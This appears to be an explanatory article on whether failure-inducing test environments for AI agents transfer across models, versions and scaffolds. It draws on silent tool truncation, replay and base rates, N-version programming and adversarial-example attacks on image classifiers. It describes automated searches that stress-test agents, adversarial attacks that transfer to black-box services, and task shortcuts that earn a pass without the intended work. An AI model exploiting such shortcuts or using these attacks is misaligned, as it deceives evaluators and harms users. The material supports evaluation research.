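# Whether environments that make one AI agent fail also break other models, versions and scaffolds

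## What does it mean for an agent's failure to transfer?

An AI agent is a language model together with a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), the software that lets the model act over many steps. The scaffold turns some of the model's text into actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. It also controls how much of the history the model sees and when the agent stops. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

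Agents still fail in many situations, and researchers have built automated searches to find these situations. Each search usually runs against one agent. A failure transfers if the situation that caused it also breaks a different model, a later version of the same model, or the same model in another scaffold.

An environment configuration is the complete set of conditions an agent encounters: the task, the data, how the tools behave, and any faults or content a tester has planted. A run is one execution of an agent in one configuration. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next in the same configuration. A checker, which may be a program or another model, decides whether a run succeeded. It often does this by looking at what the agent changed, such as whether a booking is in the database, rather than at whether the agent said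 it made the booking.

In an invented example, a wholesaler has 340 customers, and the manager asks an agent how much they owe altogether. The agent calls a tool that lists customers and their balances. The tool returns only the first 50 customers, with no sign in the output that there are more, although it accepts a page number that would let the agent get the rest. The agent adds up the 50 balances and reports the sum as the company's total. The checker computes the true total from the whole database and marks the run a failure.

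*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a very similar case at the Pilsudski Institute in New York, which runs a research agent over its historical archive. A search tool there fetched at most 20 documents and opened its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched for the year 1920.

### How a search finds failing configurations

Testers can find such cases by chance, but an automated search can find many more. The ProbeAgent system (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a benchmark task that the agent has already failed once. A language model builds a variant of the task with its own environment and checker. Before the variant is accepted, the system confirms that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails, and a separate model checks for shortcuts and missing instructions. The agent then attempts the variant. If it fails, a language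 model reads the record of the run, proposes a cause, and builds more tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the subject matter, data or file format. Across 22 pairings of model and scaffold, this process collected 1,244 explained failures.

Other searches borrow from fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. U-Fuzz, the system in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), begins with a question and the memory an agent has built up from earlier conversations. It alters one or the other, runs the agent, checks for a failure, and keeps the useful alterations as starting points for later rounds.

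### Swapping the model, the version or the scaffold

The source agent is the agent that the search ran against. A target agent is any other agent later run in the same configuration. A target can differ from the source in its model, model version or scaffold, which are the three axes of transfer.

Suppose the wholesaler puts another company's model into the same scaffold and changes nothing else. The new model receives the same 50 rows. It may add them up as the old one did, or it may treat the round number as a sign of missing rows and request page two. *AgentCheck* (2026) made a similar comparison by giving five agents identical, fixed tool responses. They scored between 77 and 105 out of 120, and all five did worst on data that was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but came with no error message. In one scenario, the question was about India's current population and the tool returned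 the 2011 census. Three agents passed the old figure on as current, while two read the year field and gave the latest figure, so the failure transferred only partially.

If the wholesaler instead upgrades to a newer version of its old model, the truncated list tests whether the maker has trained the habit away. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) offers rough evidence on this. It reruns a 2024 benchmark of office tasks on 24 models released between 2023 and 2026, including many successive GPT models from OpenAI. Many of the benchmark's search tools return at most five results. In 2024, when the best agent completed 43% of tasks, one of the main errors was treating those five results as the full set. By June 2026 the best agent completed 98% and the error was rarer, but even the strongest models still sometimes made it, although the tool's description states the limit.

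Changing the scaffold is different because it can change what the model sees. A scaffold that fetched every page before handing over the result would remove the wholesaler's truncation, and the same model might then get the total right. A scaffold can also introduce truncation. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux system's activity. Its scaffold cut long tool results at a fixed length, so 3,827 of 11,189 results lost their ends before the model saw them. Within those shortened results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%, purely because of where each appeared in the text.

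Sehgal and his co-authors also read the code of seven agent frameworks. One has code that keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, another deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters, and three don't shorten output. So the wholesaler could repair its tool to return all 340 customers, move to a framework that keeps only 500 characters, and get the wrong total again.

### The configuration, the condition and the mechanism

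When a target agent also gets the wholesaler's total wrong, saying that "the failure" has transferred can mean several things, some much broader than others.

In the narrowest sense, a failure transfers if another agent also fails in the exact same configuration, with the same customers, the same question and the same tool that returns 50 results per page. If the question asked for the average balance instead, that agent may or may not fail.

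The configuration is hard because of an underlying condition, in this case silent truncation, where a tool leaves out part of a result without any sign that it has done so. The same condition can occur in a mailbox search or a list of files, and it is common. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools from public servers and toolkits that cap their results, about two in five give no sign that more records exist. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, likewise found that silent failures most often affected completeness.

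The mechanism is whatever goes wrong inside the agent. In the wholesaler example, a natural guess is that the agent does not check whether a list is complete before adding it up. An agent with that habit could also fail without a truncated tool output, for instance by totalling a month's invoices before the last ones have arrived. Two agents can also fail in the same configuration through different mechanisms. If one never requests page two and the other fetches all seven pages but adds them up incorrectly, the checker records a wrong total for both. Huang and colleagues give a similar case in which a missing report may mean that the computation was too hard or that the agent stopped before saving its result, and these problems need different repairs.

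An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows why it matters to distinguish condition from mechanism. They asked agents to do something irreversible to a named record, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two reservations matched the name. In one version, the search displayed one reservation and a count of two. The 36 earlier agents acted on the displayed reservation in 54% of runs. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two from the GPT-6 family, never did; they opened the second record first. In another version, the search displayed one reservation and no count. The earlier agents then acted in 79% of runs and the newest models in 93 to 100%.

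The counted version is evidence that the newest models have not inherited the old weakness, since they do look when something points to a second record. A tester with only the silent version would conclude that they had. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if every lookup would return the same result whether one reservation matches or two, an agent that has not yet questioned the user must go ahead equally often in both cases. They therefore treat the silent version as a test of the tool more than of the agent. If all agents fail that version, the common cause is missing information.

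The agent is more at fault in the wholesaler's case, because it could have requested page two. But in *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined session logs from software that connects coding agents to tools and found no case in which an agent requested a second chunk of a long result.

The mechanism may also be broader than a failure to check completeness. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of agents built on six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no planted fault. Kraishan interprets this as agents responding more to error signals than to the content of the result. If so, the truncated list is one of many faults without an error message that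 the same agents would miss.

### Replay, transfer and base rates

The same agent can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next, so a single failure is weak evidence even about that agent. Kraishan compared pairs of runs of the same model on the same task, with no planted fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A search that tries hundreds of configurations and keeps those where the agent failed will therefore keep some where it failed by chance. A tester can check for this by rerunning the configurations that broke the source agent. The replay rate is how often that agent fails again.

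The transfer rate is how often a target agent fails on configurations that broke the source agent. It means little without the base failure rate, which is how often an agent fails on comparable configurations that nobody selected for failure. Suppose a search against the wholesaler's agent finds 40 failing configurations, and a tester runs each one ten times on both the source and a target. The source fails in 280 of its 400 runs, a replay rate of 70%, and the target fails in 180, a transfer rate of 45%. If the target's base failure rate is 40%, the selected configurations are barely more likely to break it than ordinary ones, so the search has found little that transfers. If its base failure rate is 5%, they are nine times as likely to break it, so at least some of the failure has transferred.

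The transfer rate should be read against the replay rate. If the transfer rate were 45% and the replay rate 50%, the configurations would be nearly as hard for the target as for the source. If the replay rate were 100%, the target would fail less than half as often as the source. Even a high transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents share a weakness, because every agent fails an impossible task. Styles and Miller found such tasks in their own benchmark. They asked the agent to find the person with the fewest tasks, but the search tool showed only five tasks at a time and no tool listed the people.

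### What depends on the answer

Whether a failure transfers helps show what to fix. If the wholesaler's wrong total appears with only one model, that model needs to be retrained or replaced. If it depends on the scaffold, the scaffold needs to change. If nearly every agent gets it wrong, changing the tool would probably take the least work. Jeffries gave agents from three model families the same search results with the old wording and with a new wording that stated the cut-off and warned against treating the list as complete. With the new wording, the share of answers that gave an unsupported total for the whole archive fell from 62% to 0%.

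In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a medical-records tool that returned partial records by default, which caused errors in three different OpenAI models. One of their fixes made the tool state how many records existed and how many it had returned. With this and other changes to the environment, GPT-4.1's failures to find the needed records dropped from ten to none in a set of 30 tasks, though the agent now ran out of its budget of tokens or turns on four tasks. Changing the wording does not always work. Jeffries's agents still presented document numbers as page-scan numbers in 94% of answers after the tool labelled the numbers, down from 100% before.

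Transfer also determines whether old failures make good tests for new systems. Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and to keep the solved ones as regression tests, which detect when a change breaks something that used to work. A test drawn from silent truncation is likely to stay useful across several generations of models if the truncation itself makes the task hard. If the failure came from a quirk of one model, the next model will pass the test, and the developer will learn very little about the new model's weaknesses.

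If failures transfer, many deployed agents could also fail at once. Two agents that each get 10% of totals wrong, independently, will both be wrong 1% of the time. If both fail on the same lists, that rises to 10%, and having one agent check the other's sums won't catch any of the errors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to show the same effect in whole fleets, where a fault stays local if every agent runs its own model but reaches all of them together if they share one. The market is closer to the shared case, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%.

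Using a second company's agent may protect against errors less than it seems to. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. Nobody yet knows whether that pattern holds outside finance. If it does, a wholesaler who uses one company's agent to check a total from another company's agent could get the same wrong number from both.

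## What besides a shared weakness can make a failure transfer?

When two companies' agents both get the wholesaler's total wrong, a shared bad habit is only one possible cause. The configuration may be hard for any agent. The source agent may have failed by chance, in which case the search picked an ordinary configuration and the target is failing at its ordinary rate. Or the test may be defective, because the task is impossible or the checker rejects correct answers. A transfer rate alone is compatible with all of these causes.

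### Why independently written programs fail together

Software engineers studied the effect of difficulty decades before language-model agents existed. In N-version programming, N teams separately write a program to the same specification, all N programs run on every input, and the system takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models produce cheap code. The method works best if the programs fail independently, because they then seldom fail on the same input.

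Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why teams that work independently still produce programs that fail together. They imagine the whole population of programmers who might write to the specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of their programs that fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this the difficulty function. If someone picks two programs at random, they fail independently on any given input, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

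P(both fail) = mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than they would under independence, even if they were written separately.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%, because the condition affects both coins even though neither coin affects the other.

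The effect can be large even when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If the programs failed independently, it would cut the rate by a factor of more than 100,000.

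Two agents from different companies are less alike than two programmers drawn from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, giving each method its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is high if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

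Testing can change how much programs' failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen to agents if their makers all train them on the same public benchmarks.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight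 and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases. They counted a failure if a version crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher or classroom can't be the whole explanation.

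In these counts, transfer also depends on direction. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so a search run against the Virginia program would have shown 100% transfer to the Irvine program. The Irvine program failed on 936 cases in total, and the Virginia program failed on only 323 of those, so a search run against the Irvine program would have shown 35% transfer to the Virginia program.

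Programs can share a mistake and still fail on different inputs. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computer arithmetic has limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight cases. A tester who replayed one program's failures on the other three would have seen little transfer and missed the shared mistake.

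Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures, because some special cases are hard in several parts of the problem at once. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which analyzed 20 redundant programs, found that both related and unrelated errors caused coincident failures. For agents, this means that failures can transfer at a high rate without a common mechanism, and that agents with a common mechanism can still have a low transfer rate on exact configurations.

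### A measure that corrects for base rates

The same mathematics connects the transfer rate, the replay rate and the base failure rates. Let a(x) be the probability that agent A fails in configuration x, and b(x) the probability that agent B does. The means, variances and covariances below are over the pool of configurations that the search draws from, so mean(a) and mean(b) are the agents' base failure rates.

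Suppose the search draws configurations at random, runs A once on each, and keeps the ones where A fails. It keeps x with probability a(x), so a configuration that A fails half the time is five times as likely to end up in the collection as one that A fails a tenth of the time. B's average failure probability on the collection is therefore mean(ab) / mean(a). By the definition of covariance, mean(ab) = mean(a) × mean(b) + Cov(a,b). Dividing by mean(a) gives

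transfer rate = mean(b) + Cov(a,b) / mean(a)

For the replay rate, A takes B's place, and the covariance of a with itself is its variance:

replay rate = mean(a) + Var(a) / mean(a)

If the tester subtracts each agent's base rate and divides one result by the other, mean(a) cancels:

(transfer rate − mean(b)) / (replay rate − mean(a)) = Cov(a,b) / Var(a)

This ratio, which can be called normalised transfer, is the increase in B's failure rate due to the selection divided by the increase in A's. It is negative if the selected configurations are easier than average for B, and 0 if they are as hard as average. It is 1 if they raise both failure rates by the same number of percentage points, and more than 1 if they raise B's by more.

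For example, suppose A fails with probability 0.8 on a tenth of the configurations and 0.1 on the rest, so its base failure rate is 17% and its replay rate is 43%. B also fails with probability 0.8 on the configurations that are hard for it and 0.1 on the rest.

| Configurations that are hard for B | B's base failure rate | Transfer rate | Normalised transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth as for A | 17% | 43% | 1 |
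| Half of that tenth and no others | 13.5% | 26% | 0.5 |
| None | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| A different tenth | 17% | 14% | −0.11 |

In the top row, B fails exactly as A does, yet the transfer rate is only 43%. The two bottom rows show why the base rate matters. In both, A's hard configurations are no harder than the rest for B. The transfer rate is still higher when B has hard configurations that differ from A's than when it has none, because B fails more often overall.

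Normalised transfer does not correct for difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks take 10 steps and half take 100, and each agent has a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each step, A by misreading a number and B by mistyping a file name. Each agent fails about 10% of the short tasks and 63% of the long ones, for a base rate of 36%. The replay and transfer rates are both 56%, so normalised transfer is 1, although the agents have no mistake in common. Among the long tasks alone, B fails 63% of the time whether or not A failed, so the apparent transfer disappears. Length is easy to measure and hold constant, but other sources of difficulty may not be.

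The derivation also assumes that the agents' runs are independent once the configuration is fixed. This isn't true if both agents use a live website on a day when it is down, or if A alters files that B then uses. Both agents then fail for a reason that the configuration doesn't record, and the transfer rate comes out too high.

Adaptive searches also violate the assumption that the search draws configurations without regard to A. In Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent system, each new kind of failure prompts three related tasks, so later tasks cluster around A's known failures. If a tester subtracts base rates measured on ordinary tasks, some of the apparent transfer may come from the subject matter the search settled on, which could be hard for every agent. It is fairer to measure the base rate on all the tasks the search proposed, including those A passed.

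Clustering also weakens the evidence, because 40 failures may all be variants of one. Huang and colleagues warn that failure counts from their adaptive searches are not matched comparisons. When they compare agents on a fixed set of tasks, they leave out the tasks that ProbeAgent built to reproduce a particular agent's failure.

### Failures found by luck

In the table's example, suppose the search draws 1,000 configurations, 100 hard for A and 900 easy, and runs A once on each. A fails about 80 of the hard ones and, at a 10% failure rate, about 90 of the easy ones. More than half of the 170 configurations in the collection are therefore easy ones, which A passes 90% of the time. This is why A fails only 43% of reruns, although it fails the hard configurations 80% of the time.

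Conventional software has much less of this problem. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program that fails on an input will normally fail on it again until someone fixes the fault. They add that some failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on hidden conditions, such as what other programs are doing on the same computer. Tandem's fault-tolerant machines ran two copies of the same software, coupled loosely enough that their states differed, and this arrangement survived 82% of software-caused failures. An agent's behaviour varies much more, as Kraishan's paired runs showed.

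Chance failures can look like transfer. In the table's third row, B has no hard configurations, but it would still fail about 17 of the 170 if the tester ran it once on each. A report that listed those 17 as failures common to both agents would look convincing, even though B would pass each of them nine times out of ten.

Chance failures can also hide real transfer, because they add easy configurations to the collection and dilute the hard ones. A tester can remove many of the easy ones by rerunning A and keeping only the configurations it fails both times. This leaves about 64 hard and nine easy configurations, and raises the replay rate from 43% to 71%. If B shares half of A's hard configurations, its transfer rate rises from 26% to 41%, while normalised transfer stays at 0.5. Two studies that filter their failures differently can therefore report very different transfer rates for the same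 pair of agents.

Testers have to measure the replay rate using only new runs. Each configuration is in the collection because the agent failed on it, so counting those original failures would inflate the rate.

### Tests that no agent can pass

An impossible task fails every agent on every run, so even a few can badly distort the results. In the table's third row, nothing that is hard for A is hard for B. Making one configuration in 20 impossible raises that row's transfer rate from 10% to 31% and its normalised transfer from 0 to 0.48. Rerunning A makes the distortion worse, because it filters out failures that happened by chance but keeps every impossible task.

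Huang and colleagues report how often automatically built tests are defective. In ProbeAgent, a language model has up to five rounds, or 30 minutes, to build each task. Over 1,451 build rounds, the execution checks (the reference solution must pass and doing nothing must fail) rejected 349 candidates. The model that reviews the instructions and checker rejected another 638, or 58% of those that had passed the execution checks.

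Some of these defects would make capable agents fail together. In 255 rounds, the checker enforced a requirement that the instructions never stated. In 220, the instructions left out a rule the agent needed, and in 92 they were impossible to follow as written. The most common defect, a shortcut that earns a pass without the intended work, was found in 565 rounds and has the opposite effect. If B takes the shortcut and A doesn't, B appears not to share A's weakness, and the transfer rate comes out too low.

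Execution checks miss unstated requirements because the same builder writes both the reference solution and the checker. Suppose the instructions in a test for the wholesaler's agent ask only for the total, but the checker accepts only "84,210.00". The reference solution prints the comma and the decimals, so it passes. An agent that adds up all 340 balances correctly and reports 84210 fails, and so does every other agent that leaves out the comma.

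This limits what one of Huang and colleagues' audits can show. They reran the reference solutions for nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all the solutions passed, so the tasks were possible and the checkers accepted at least one answer. But the reference solution would also pass a test like the wholesaler's.

Their manual audit suggests that such cases are not rare. In a random sample of 20 environments, six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format, including one with a wrong value. Some ambiguous formats required exact spacing or a field order that the instructions didn't specify. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Most of these ambiguities may do little harm, though, since Huang and colleagues attributed only 1.9% of the 940 failures they classified to formatting and 3.1% to the scaffold. The same model,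 GPT-5.6-sol, builds and reviews the tasks, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

Discarding every task that all agents fail isn't a good solution either, because a study of transfer would lose its clearest examples of shared failure along with the broken tests. In a pilot with 20 environments, all the tested agents failed ten, and Huang and colleagues drew their comparison set from the other ten. This makes sense for ranking agents, since a task that every agent fails can't distinguish between them.

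*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that uses a planner to check whether a task is possible. It tests agents in games and simulations. Most of these agents were trained by trial and error, and none is built on a language model. AIProbe varies the settings of the environment, such as the size of a grid and the position of obstacles, and spreads its samples evenly over the range of each setting. The planner, a search algorithm with the same available actions as the agent, then tries sequences of actions in the simulator and backs up whenever it reaches a bad state. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner finds a safe way to the goal, and to the environment if the planner finds that no safe way exists.

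In one of the simulations, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Of 10,000 configurations, about 6,815 had no safe route. The standard agent made no mistakes on the rest, so a search against it would have found thousands of failures, all on impossible grids, and every one would have transferred to any other agent. Mehta and colleagues also built versions of the agent with deliberate defects, such as not knowing where the lava was. These also failed about 2,138 of the solvable grids. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, only about 25 of 10,000 configurations were impossible and the standard agent made about 263 errors, so the share of impossible tasks in one environment is a poor guide to the share in another.

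The planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations of the game Flappy Bird, so their status is unknown. It also requires actions to have predictable effects, so Mehta and colleagues could not use it to sort the failures of a simulated walking robot. An agent that writes free text and code has far too many possible actions for a planner to search exhaustively.

A planner can also make a task look fairer than it is, because it can try an action, see the result and go back. In the silent version of Zhao and colleagues' reservation task, a planner could try actions in the simulator until the checker reported success. The task would then count as possible and the failure as the agent's fault, even though the agent had no sign of the second reservation and could not undo a cancellation. For such tasks, the reference solver should see only what the agent sees.

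Conflicting instructions fall somewhere between a hard task and a defective one, and they are central to a claim of transfer in *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026). The study started with 45 prompts that test reasoning, instruction-following and tool use. A language model rewrote each prompt, for instance by adding a misleading detail or a conflicting requirement, until a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave an answer that was judged a failure. Three models judged the answers, and a fourth settled disagreements. All 45 prompts eventually produced a failure. Khandelwal then gave 15 of the rewritten prompts to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, reported that a substantial fraction also made it fail, and concluded that the prompts expose general patterns of behaviour.

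The evidence for this is thin. Khandelwal gives no transfer rate and lists among the study's limitations that the result comes from a preliminary manual review. Even an exact count would leave much uncertainty, since 10 failures out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from 42% to 85%. Khandelwal also reports neither a replay rate for the small model nor a base rate for the large one. Both models belong to the Llama family, so transfer between them is weak evidence about models from other companies. The 70B model also wrote most of the rewritten prompts and was one of the three judges, so it is an odd choice for an independent target.

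Transfer was highest for prompts with ambiguous or conflicting constraints. One of the original prompts asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. The expected answer keeps to three sentences, and the small model failed by writing several paragraphs. A person might reasonably write a three-sentence summary and then a longer explanation. If the 70B model also gives a longer answer, the two models may share a weakness with conflicting constraints, or both may have interpreted an unclear request in a reasonable way that the test's author did not allow for.

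## What did research on adversarial examples find about transfer?

Researchers have studied transfer longest in image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly and a copy that looks identical to people but gets a different label.

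Adversarial examples are cleaner evidence about transfer than failed agent runs. A photograph of a panda that has been altered to fool a classifier still shows a panda, so the task still has a right answer. A trained classifier also normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so the error's replay rate is normally 100%.

### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a neural network give it a wrong label of their choice. Barely visible changes made AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, label a series of pictures "ostrich".

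The researchers had reason to expect that the exact change needed to fool a network would be specific to one training run. To test this, they divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered a separate set of test images until a network trained on one half misread all of them. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misread 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same strength. But when they enlarged the alterations by about two thirds, the second network misread 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong noise.

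When the failure rate under the noise is the baseline, normalised transfer between the two networks rises from about 0.04 to 0.41 only because the alterations are larger, so even one pair of networks had no single rate of transfer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a reason. The simplest classifier is linear: it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If a picture has n pixels and the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by

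change in score = ε × m × n

A digit image has 784 pixels. Suppose a linear model's weights average 0.1 in size, and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score. A typical pixel adds only 0.005, but together they add 3.9. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave almost linearly near any given picture, so the same method works on them, with the gradient in place of the weights. For each pixel, the gradient gives how much a small increase would raise the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a change that fools one should often fool another.

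"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether the weakness comes from quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out in a group. The test combined twelve networks into one classifier. The networks differed only in their random starting points and other random choices during training. Images designed to fool just one member gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%, only slightly below the 91.1% from images designed to fool all twelve. So most of the weakness did not come from randomness in one network's training. It could still have come from the design or the data, which all twelve shared.

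### Causing any error and causing a chosen error

Those experiments mostly used digits and other small images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers took 100 photographs that five networks all labelled correctly, and altered them until one network gave them any wrong label. The other networks then mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs, depending on the pair of networks. Random noise of similar strength caused errors on 14% to 33%.

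When each photograph was instead altered to produce one chosen wrong label, the source network gave that label every time, but the other networks gave it at most 4% of the time.

Liu and colleagues found a likely reason by mapping how each network's label for a photograph changes as the photograph is altered in two directions. Each network still labels the photograph correctly within a region around the original. The edges of these regions lined up well across the five networks, so an alteration that takes a photograph out of one region usually takes it out of the others. Far beyond the edges, the networks gave different labels. An alteration meant to cause any error can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, but one meant to produce a chosen label transfers only if the networks also agree on the labels outside these regions.

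The maps also showed that one network, VGG-16, gave a wrong label in a small area inside the region it otherwise labeled correctly. The other networks had no such area, so a photograph altered just enough to land there fools only VGG-16. This may partly explain why very small alterations transferred so badly, fooling the source network every time but the others at most 16% of the time.

A checker that records only pass or fail counts any error, so transfer rates for agents resemble the easier of these two results.

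Liu and colleagues altered photographs to make four networks at once give a chosen wrong label, then tested the photographs on a fifth network. The chosen label transferred to the fifth network for 11% to 46% of the photographs. When any wrong label would do, the fifth network mislabelled at least 94%. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) connects this kind of attack to human vision, because the alterations start to resemble features a person would recognise. If they do, searching against several networks favours patterns that really do suggest the wrong label.

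Liu's team reported two other results that help show which targets count as independent. Photographs altered to fool VGG-16 also fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than those built against ResNet-101 (79%) or ResNet-152 (82%), which belong to the same family as ResNet-50. The team also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data they did not know. They subjectively judged Clarifai's labels irrelevant for 57% of the photographs built against VGG-16 alone and 76% of those built against four networks.

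*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the field's usual measure, the fooling rate, as the number of examples that fool both models divided by the number that fool the source. This is a transfer rate with no correction for the base rate. Liu's team started with photographs that every network labels correctly, which removes errors that the target would have made anyway. The comparison with noise is still needed to account for errors that any disturbance of the same size would cause.

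### How much of the weakness two networks share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how much the inputs that fool one model overlap with those that fool another in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). For each digit image, they looked for alterations at right angles to one another, so that none was a blend of the others. On average, they found 44 that fooled the source network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper target network. Random blends of the alterations fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The failures therefore filled a broad region instead of a few isolated points. For two convolutional networks, the type then standard for images, they found only 15 such alterations, about two of which transferred.

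They also measured how far an image must move before each network changes its answer. In the direction of an adversarial alteration, the first network's answer changed after 1.64 units, and the second network's changed on average 0.32 units from that point, so an attacker who overshoots slightly will fool both. When they trained the second network on adversarial examples to defend it, the gap grew only to 0.63, far too small to stop the alterations of size 5 that they were using. An earlier experiment by Goodfellow and his co-authors was more encouraging. Their network misread 89.4% of the images designed against it, while a larger network trained on adversarial examples misread 19.6% of the images designed against the original. Images designed against the larger network still fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

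Tramèr's team made one of its alterations without using any network. To disguise a 3 as a 7, they moved the image in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7. People could still read the digits, but the accuracy of four types of classifier fell from at least 98% to between 39% and 76%. The alteration was not tailored to any of them, so this shared weakness must come largely from the data and the task.

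Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave a formula for the overlap. Let g_s be the source's gradient on some input and g_t the target's. If an attacker can change the input by a total of ε, the most damaging small change for the source is a step of length ε along g_s. To a first approximation, this step raises the target's loss by

ε × (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖

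where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖g_s‖ is the length of g_s. A step designed directly against the target would raise its loss by ε‖g_t‖. Dividing the first by the second gives the gradient alignment:

R = (g_s · g_t) / (‖g_s‖ ‖g_t‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When R is 1, the transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one, and when R is 0, it does none. Because R is relative to the best attack on the same target, a robust target with a small gradient can have a high R and still rarely fail.

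In tests on handwritten digits and on software that detects Android malware, alignment was correlated with transfer. Complex targets were easier to fool than simpler models of the same type, but simpler models were better sources of attacks that transfer. A complex model's loss varies irregularly between inputs, in ways that depend on its training examples, so a search against it can find a failure that would disappear if the same model were retrained on a new sample.

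The choice of search method can have a similar effect. With one pair of networks, Tramèr's team got a 95% transfer rate by taking a simple step along the gradient, but 17% by solving exactly for failures within the small region where the source network is perfectly linear. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) likewise suggests that the methods best at fooling the source network may transfer worst. By analogy, a long search against one agent could find many failures that transfer badly, even if that agent shares important weaknesses with others.

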